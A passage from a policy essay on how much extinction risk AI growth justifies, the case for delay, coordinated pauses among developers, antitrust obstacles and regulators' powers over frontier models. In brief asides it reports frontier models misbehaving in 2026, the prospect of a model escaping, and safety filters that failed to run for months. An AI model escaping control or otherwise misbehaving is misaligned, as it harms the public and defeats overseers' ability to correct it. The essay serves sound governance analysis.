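where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another increase in income, so *v* rises until further growth is no longer worth the risk. Jones estimates that *v* is about 6 in the United States today, because Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000, while the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

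If AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, *g*/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, whereas when γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit.

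| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Doubling the annual risk to 2% changes every answer to zero, because the ratio *g*/δ falls to 5, below today's *v* of 6, so society should not start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. No existing test could settle whether the risk is 1% or 2%, yet that difference would decide whether humanity should take a one-in-three chance of extinction or switch the AI off immediately.

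Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble at the moment of adoption and allows AI to lengthen lives. For γ = 2, with today's consumption set at 1, a society's total well-being per person is

7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*)

where *m* is the annual death rate and 0.01 is the rate at which society discounts the future, after allowing for births. Without AI, Jones assumes a death rate of 1% and growth of 2%, which gives a total of 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total is about 342. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by 342 exceeds 325, so society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%.

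Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Halving the death rate raises both much more, to about 458 and 29% when combined with 10% growth. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are in the same units, so the benefit of longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
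|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

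Few people would accept those odds, which is a reason to doubt the assumptions. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could lower the acceptable risk. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a later commentary, points out two more assumptions: that society can make a collective decision about AI, which the commentary calls "a big if", and that the decider adds up everyone's well-being without regard to who gets it.

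Even in Jones's own model, the risk a person would accept depends heavily on how much they consume. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, an American with average consumption would accept an annual risk of up to about 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much would accept 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. These people could vote differently even if they agreed on every fact about the technology and had the same attitude to risk. A committee of well-paid experts might therefore be more cautious than many of the people it represents.

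### Waiting to learn more

Jones's planner knows the risk and cannot reduce it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society doesn't know whether a new technology will cause a disaster, but becomes more confident that it won't with every year that passes without one. If a disaster does happen, some parts of the economy that have adopted the technology will be unable to switch back. Waiting is therefore valuable even to a planner who isn't particularly averse to risk. Gans (2024) describes this as a precautionary motive for delay.

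Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A disaster would cause annual damage of one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

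Acemoglu and Lensman find that, counterintuitively, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that a technology's capacity for harm grows with its usefulness, so a faster-improving one would do more damage if it went wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit. The abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), limits this result to cases in which the damage is large.

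Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax could correct this if the government knew enough about each sector to set the right rate. If it doesn't, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record of safety. For AI, this might mean letting a model write software for years before it runs a power grid.

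The weakest assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that early use may speed up learning, though it may also increase the danger. If people discover an AI model's faults mainly by using it, they might learn little from 40 years of very cautious adoption. This is a reason to make small, reversible releases, which provide evidence without committing everyone, but not to publish a model's weights, which is irreversible.

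An extension of Jones's model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, examined whether society should pause before using AI. In August 2025, its author reported that the code had searched too narrow a range of possibilities for the best pause. In the corrected results, some pause was best in certain cases. A regulator relying on such a model would want both its code and its philosophical assumptions checked.

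### A medical breakthrough with a small risk of extinction

A hypothetical model would speed up medical research enough to save 2 million lives a year worldwide, but would carry a one-off 1 in 1,000 risk that everyone dies. Everyone would be exposed to that risk and might one day need the medicines.

Under a fixed ceiling on risk, the decision depends on where the regulator sets the limit. A ceiling of 1% would allow the model, while a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would forbid it, even if the model would save 100 million lives over the next 50 years.

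Cost-benefit analysis gives a more useful answer. With eight billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 1,000 amounts to 8 million expected deaths, while the model would save 2 million lives a year. If the only alternative were never to use the model, the analysis would favour release as long as the medical benefits lasted more than four years. But suppose that a year of safety research could halve the risk. Waiting that year would lead to 2 million deaths that the model could have prevented, but it would avoid 4 million expected deaths, so the delay would be worthwhile. If a second year halved the risk again, it would avoid only 2 million more expected deaths, the same number that the delay would cause. The best policy would be to wait for a year or two and then release the model.

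People who oppose slowing down are right that delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. A cure for cancer that arrives next year can't help someone who dies of it during a pause this year. In Jones's most hopeful scenario, AI halves a death rate of 1%, so a year's delay would mean about 40 million more deaths in a world of eight billion. Even eliminating the risk of a disaster that would kill 10 million people could not make up for that. But a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, counting only the people alive today.

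Jones's high cut-offs are therefore a poor argument against a pause. He compares using AI now with never using it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% today. With γ at 2, 10% growth and deaths halved, going ahead would be justified in his model, since the cut-off is 29%. But if a year's work could reduce the risk to 15%, waiting would save 400 million lives in expectation and lose 40 million. Jones himself says it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered further. The important unknown is how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, which his model does not estimate.

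How many deaths a delay causes also depends on who is delaying. If rivals would develop the same medicines on schedule, a six-week delay by one company causes few deaths, and it prevents little harm for the same reason. When all companies stop, both effects can be large. A critic who says that a pause by one company would achieve nothing can't also claim that it would cause millions of deaths. Even a general pause on releasing models might delay treatments by less than the length of the pause, because new drugs still have to go through clinical trials.

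Consent looks easier to obtain here than for an unreliable Amharic model, since the people who bear the risk also benefit. But they don't benefit equally. A patient with two years to live may want the model immediately, while a healthy 20-year-old has reason to wait for a safer version. People who can't afford the medicines would share the danger and get little in return, so a fair bargain might require the developer to supply the medicines to them cheaply. Delay doesn't have everyone's consent either, because a majority that votes to wait imposes a risk of death on patients who wanted to go ahead.

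### Technical questions and questions of value

Evidence could in principle settle how likely a model is to cause a disaster, how many lives it would save, and how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk. But how much the deaths of future people matter, and whether extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries, are moral questions that evidence could not settle. Jones's γ, which describes how much people value extra income, is partly an empirical question and partly a moral one. Economists can estimate it from people's behaviour, but using that estimate to decide for everyone is a moral choice.

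Even the technical questions have no agreed answers. Anthropic's August report, as Mowshowitz describes it, estimates the risk that a well-resourced group will create and use a biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. For each group, the company puts the chance of a serious attempt at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that someone then releases the weapon at 5 to 20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Across all such groups, the estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low.

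The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400, and choosing between them is partly a judgement about who should bear the consequences of not knowing the true risk. Someone who gives both ends equal weight gets an average of about 1 in 100, almost all of it from the higher figure. Someone who wants firm evidence before restricting a useful product might plan for the lower figure.

Some of the evidence is also thinner than a rating of "low" suggests. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's February report. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. Safeguards may not work as described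 either. The Next Web reports that for 11 months Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, where about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with its models.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called questions that mix facts and values in this way "wicked" problems. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) contrasts them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because how people describe it depends on which solution they have in mind. Work on it has no clear end. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and each attempt has consequences that the planner can't undo.

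People disagree about what would make AI safe enough because they worry about different risks. Someone who fears that models will be stolen will ask for better security, while someone who fears losing control of them will ask for alignment research. A third person might object even to a perfectly obedient model because it gives its owner too much power. Developers can always run another test, and passing it never proves that the next model is safe.

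But parts of the problem are tame. For example, engineers can measure how often a filter blocks requests for help with a weapon. Limited releases also make the decision less wicked because developers can correct some mistakes. Training a model that might escape, or publishing its weights, makes mistakes harder to correct.

Rittel and Webber thought that planners should approach wicked problems through argument among the people involved, because expertise doesn't entitle anyone to choose the goals. This is a reason to hear from patients and taxpayers as well as engineers. The argument still needs a deadline, since people die of treatable diseases while it goes on, and rival developers may continue to build.

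## Agreements between developers to slow down or pause

In a coordinated pause, two or more developers halt specified work at the same time because each has agreed to halt if the others do. For example, they might agree to stop all training for three months. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but each decided separately after its own models misbehaved, and each could restart whenever it liked. Pacing sets the speed of development and may include pauses. For example, companies might agree that no training run will use more than twice the computing power of the last one.

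Companies can also hold back together without an agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each fears starting a race. To an outsider, this would look the same as a pact. But a company that sped up would not be breaking a promise, and under American law the lack of an agreement can decide whether the companies have done anything illegal.

### A pause that starts with a failed test

The most detailed plan dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous model. Their scheme has five steps:

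1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
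4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, probably under an outsider's supervision.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

An agreement to pause after a model fails a test differs from a general moratorium. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause training for six months. None did, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), because none could be confident that the others would follow. A failed test doesn't solve that problem, but it gives researchers a dangerous model to study and a specific fault to fix. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) similarly argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Amodei thought an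 extra year or two would be far more useful now.

Alaga and Schuett don't say how dangerous a result must be, or how similar two models must be, before one company's failed test stops another's work. If "similar" meant trained with at least half as much computing power, a rival could avoid the pause by training a model with 49% as much. They want a high threshold for danger because a pause is so disruptive, but a high threshold may miss a dangerous model. Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests that many results would be too unclear to show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

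A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, if companies kept improving their methods on small models and then applied all the improvements at once. Some safety research can add to this jump, because techniques that make a model better behaved can also make it more capable. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest limiting the data and computing power that companies may use for safety research during a pause.

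### One failed test under four arrangements

Suppose it turns out that company A's new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, while company B is training a similar model. What happens next depends on which of the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme the companies are using.

| Version | Who runs the test | Who tells B | Who makes A and B stop | Who decides when they restart |
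|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | A, or testers it chooses | A, by publishing the result | Nobody, though the public may press them | Each company for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | A | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

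Under voluntary pausing, B might never hear of the danger, because A would risk bad publicity by reporting it. If A did publish the result, both companies would weigh public anger against lost sales. This is close to what happened in the summer of 2026. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions to voluntary pausing.

If developer A's model fails a test, a pausing agreement obliges A to tell developer B and both to stop. B can still break the agreement if it expects to gain more by racing than it would pay in penalties. The two could also disagree about when to restart, because B's model has not failed a test and B will probably want to resume before A has finished fixing its own.

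With a shared auditor, A and B each sign a contract with the same outside organisation and promise nothing to each other. The auditor applies the same tests to both and has less reason than either company to overlook a bad result. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes closest to being both useful and achievable. But companies could lose billions of dollars because of one organisation's judgement, and in 2023 only one group, ARC Evals (now METR), seemed able to do the job. The auditor would also have to make sure that companies deploy the model it tested. Outside testers of GPT-4, for example, examined a different version from the one OpenAI released.

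In the version backed by law, company A must report the failure to a regulator, who alerts company B and can fine either company. This is the only version in which anyone with democratic authority takes part in the decision. Alaga and Schuett want governments to adopt it eventually, but they warn that laws take time and that companies may lobby for weak ones.

None of the four gives the people at risk a vote. A shared auditor takes the decision away from the companies, but it gets its authority from contracts with them, and a company could presumably let its contract expire. In this version, the auditor also chooses how much danger counts as a failure, with input from developers.

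Alaga and Schuett saw the Frontier Model Forum as a possible intermediary. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded it in July 2023. The Forum could require each member to report a failed test and to pause when another member's model failed. Amazon and Meta have since joined, and the Forum runs a fund for safety research. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement to share information, though Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. The agreement could help members notify each other of failed tests, but there is no public sign that the Forum has made pausing a condition of membership.

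### What developers and legislators called for in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI systems might become able to design and train their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that continued in secret could take the lead.

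Anthropic added that if the means of verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. Fortune (2026) overstated this when it reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic's own offer depended on tools that nobody had built, so the company gave up nothing at the time by making it. If Anthropic meant the offer, though, it sees itself as a player in an assurance game.

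On 28 July, employees of several developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to pace development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reported.

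The site first listed 1,171 signatories. By early August there were 1,324, according to Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were better represented than these figures suggest, since the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But the statement is poor evidence of what most employees think. Mowshowitz also noted that Elon Musk's company, SpaceXAI, was conspicuously missing.

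Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, accused the signatories of playing down the risk. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the situation was worse than the statement implied, but thought a more explicit text would have lost signatures. People can support preparing for a slowdown even if they disagree about whether to slow down now. But such a broad coalition might split when somebody proposes using the tools.

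On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California went further than the employees, who had asked Washington to help build tools. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues' *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called on all frontier developers to "immediately establish" a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify independently. The legislators did not want the framework to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. They gave no thresholds or timetable. They also did not mention antitrust law, and a letter from state legislators does not protect companies from it.

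Amodei published a plan for pacing on 12 September. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outsiders confirming that companies had done so, and that it did not mean halting training. The first step was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company, and Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law hindered this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

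The endorsements from Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). None of the three men named a speed or a date, and Hassabis said the details still needed work.

Amodei also wrote that if American developers slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. With a lead of six months, a nine-month halt would put American developers three months behind, unless China halted too. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett had thought this worry overblown because they expected pauses to be short, export controls to keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese companies to hesitate for fear of the Communist Party. Their argument about short pauses still holds, but by July 2026 Axios was reporting that Chinese models with published weights were closing the gap.

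The companies did begin to talk. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That autumn, the three companies were planning their standards authority, and several developers joined the White House's voluntary commitment. As of early December, no agreement to pause is publicly known. Anthropic's June offer now looks less firm, because it decided on its November training delay alone and Amodei dismissed the idea of a pause that same month.

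### Why a pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and most agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means that no justification counts. In form, a pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

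A company that loses such a case pays treble damages, so a pause that cost customers $100 million would lead to damages of $300 million. The federal agencies could choose not to challenge a pause, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks the prospect of years in court would deter companies even if they might win. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

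The antitrust risk differs between the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because a company that decides by itself has agreed to nothing, even if its rivals make the same decision. A formal pausing agreement carries the most. The shared auditor falls in between, because the companies make no contract with one another, but a failed test at one still stops production at another. A legal duty carries no antitrust risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

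Judges may apply the rule of reason to a limit on output, instead of the per se rule, if they have little experience of that kind of arrangement or if the product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules before they can sell tickets to a match. Felstead thinks companies with an independent auditor and objective tests could try a similar argument. This argument would be hard to win, because AI companies can evidently sell their models without pausing together.

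Even under the rule of reason, companies might not be able to use safety to defend an agreement to pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their own industry. AI companies would be making almost the same argument if they defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous.

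Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not the companies' customers. The second reason is weak, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a better argument, but a judge who accepted it would have to assess how likely an AI catastrophe is, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

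To trust one another in a pause, companies need firm commitments, a duty to report failures, inspections, and penalties for cheating. Each of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could instead make independent promises without discussing them, and pass warnings through an auditor. This lowers the legal risk but also removes much of the assurance that would make a company willing to pause.

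OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but it would need the rival's consent to assist. Felstead thinks the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September, they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They argue that this makes a subscription worth less, and they want treble damages and an injunction.

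Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they intended to coordinate anyway.

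The replies of 12 September seem to be weak evidence of an agreement. Executives can believe that AI should advance more slowly without promising to slow it, and none of them said by how much. Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that the companies were meeting, but whether it shows anything illegal depends on what they discussed. OpenAI and Anthropic had openly tested each other's released models in 2025, and joint testing does not limit either company's output.

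The case also makes public promises riskier. Anthropic's offer in June depended on what others did, as do the competitor clauses in several safety frameworks. If enough companies publish matching conditions, a plaintiff can argue that they negotiated in public, though each company can argue that it acted alone.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. He concludes that companies should compete, but someone who shared his concern about private agreements could instead want a multi-stakeholder body to decide.

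### Ways to make a safety pause lawful

Felstead compares several remedies in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) and in his later article on pauses.

| Remedy | Who would have to act | What it would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the law that protects joint research, which now excludes limits on output | Congress | Courts would apply the rule of reason and award only actual damages | Companies could still lose in court |
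| Exempt the sharing of safety information, as a 2015 law does for cyber threats | Congress | A company could warn its rivals about a failed test | An agreement to stop work could still be illegal |
| Issue new guidelines on collaboration | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Companies would know how the agencies view a pause | States and customers could still sue |
| Review a specific plan in advance | Justice Department | Companies would get the department's view of that plan | States and customers could still sue |
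| Require a pause at set thresholds | Congress | Companies would be obeying the law | Congress would have to set the thresholds |

Felstead would have the research law exempt only limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, last for a limited time and are subject to a transparent process open to review. Without such conditions, the exemption could protect an ordinary cartel.

New guidelines would be the quickest remedy. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the old ones in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into replacement guidelines, and several respondents had asked for protection for AI developers that work together on safety. The agencies are not known to have issued new guidelines since.

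Ferguson's 2024 dissent gave the companies some reason for hope, but in September he doubted their sincerity, questioning why they wanted both more safety regulation and exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By October, the companies had approached both Congress and the regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one. A broad exemption would be harder to justify, because companies don't need to fix prices or divide up customers to pause a dangerous training run.

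### Whether a pause would protect the leading companies

The administration's phrase refers to a moat that keeps competitors out, and critics outside government have made the same charge. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

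The timing has added to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf's objection would stand even if Amodei's concern were genuine, because a sincere executive can still choose limits that suit his company, perhaps without noticing.

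The lower-harm game described earlier helps to explain why a company's willingness to sign an agreement is weak evidence that the agreement is meant to improve safety. Both companies in the game gained by holding back together. They would gain just as much if racing were safe but cost them the same amount of money through bigger training runs and lower prices. A cartel can therefore be as attractive to its members as a sincere safety pact, although everyone else gains from the pact and loses from the cartel.

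Who benefits from a pause also depends on which work stops. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a pause lasts four months. If every company halts all training, the leader is still six months ahead at the end, and in the meantime it can sell the best model on the market without paying to train the next one. Alaga and Schuett's scheme is worse for the leader. Only companies with similar models have to stop, so a rival with a much weaker model could keep working and cut the gap to two months. The leader might also have to restrict models it already sells.

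Alaga and Schuett worry that companies could abuse the scheme. A leading company might dishonestly trigger pauses to hold its competitors back, and lagging companies might do so to catch up. They want tests to be transparent so that other researchers can check them. They also want protection for whistleblowers, because faking a danger would probably take several teams. They advise companies not to fix prices or retaliate against developers that stay out of the scheme. A shared auditor would also help prevent false triggers, since neither leading nor lagging companies would control when a pause is triggered.

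A private pact gives its members limited protection from competitors, because it doesn't bind companies that refuse to join. If the members slowed down to protect their profits, an outsider could overtake them. They would be better protected if the government also imposed rules that were expensive for newcomers to follow, so Ferguson's suspicion about the two requests is understandable. That suspicion is a weaker objection to a regulation that applies only to the most capable models, since a small company would not be training one.

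Some of the companies' actions don't fit well with the charge that they want a slowdown because it would be profitable. OpenAI postponed its share sale, saying it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic delayed training in November, which gave its rivals a chance to catch up. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with opposition from President Trump and competition at home and abroad. If a slowdown were an easy way to make money, the profit motive would push the companies towards it.

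The charge of collusion is therefore a good reason to keep companies from writing the terms of a pause, but it doesn't justify rejecting every pause. Suspicion would be warranted if the leading companies negotiated an agreement in private under a broad antitrust exemption. They would find it much harder to use the agreement to keep out competitors if outsiders ran the tests and decided when work could resume, and if the companies had to publish the terms and renew them regularly. Those conditions might make the agreement less attractive to the companies, and an antitrust exemption could not force them to sign.

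## Government approval of training and release

A law can require companies to slow down even if they would refuse to sign an agreement to do so, but most of what people call AI regulation gives officials much less power than that.

### Five powers

Officials who regulate a developer may have up to five powers. Suppose a company has trained a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

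| Power | What officials can do | What the company can do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Make the company publish or report what it knows | Release it after describing the danger |
| Audit | Make an outsider check that the company follows its own rules or the law's | Release it if those rules allow |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or choose who does | Release it, though officials know what it can do |
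| Blocking | Order the company to stop | Release it unless officials act in time |
| Licensing | Forbid a step until they approve it | Wait for permission |

An audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, so a company with weak rules can pass even if its model is dangerous. Testing the model itself requires an evaluation.

Blocking and licensing have opposite effects when officials are slow. If developers finish 30 models a year and an office has the staff to examine only 10, the other 20 would go on sale unexamined under a blocking power but would have to wait under a licensing rule. The two also differ when the evidence is unclear. For nine months, Anthropic could not show whether its models' biological risk was low or high. If officials had needed to prove danger to block the models, they would have stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic could not have sold them if it had needed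 to prove safety to get a licence.

### The rules in force

The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives officials more power over frontier models than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice sets out one way to comply.

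Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. But the Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The Commission can't forbid a training run, and it has little power over a model that a company uses only internally.

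California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, far less than the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The state could fine a company that promised to pause at a certain threshold and didn't, but it would have a much weaker case against one that promised only to "strongly consider" pausing.

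New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators first passed would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops the ban and follows California's approach, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has enacted a related law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' rules as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

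President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to the suspension of two Anthropic models. The think tank argues that these controls and later steps amount to licensing in practice.

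That is a fair description of the effect on companies, because a company that depends on officials' goodwill has good reason to wait for their approval. But an ordinary licence has published criteria. In August, five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards and case-by-case decisions (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) asks the administration for the public process and standards it uses to decide when to restrict a model's development, release or export.

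| Rule | Strongest power over models | Can an outsider stop training? | Stop internal use? | Stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Blocking | No | Generally not | Yes, in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary evaluation | No | No | Not under the order, though officials have used export controls |

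The White House has since moved towards audits. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

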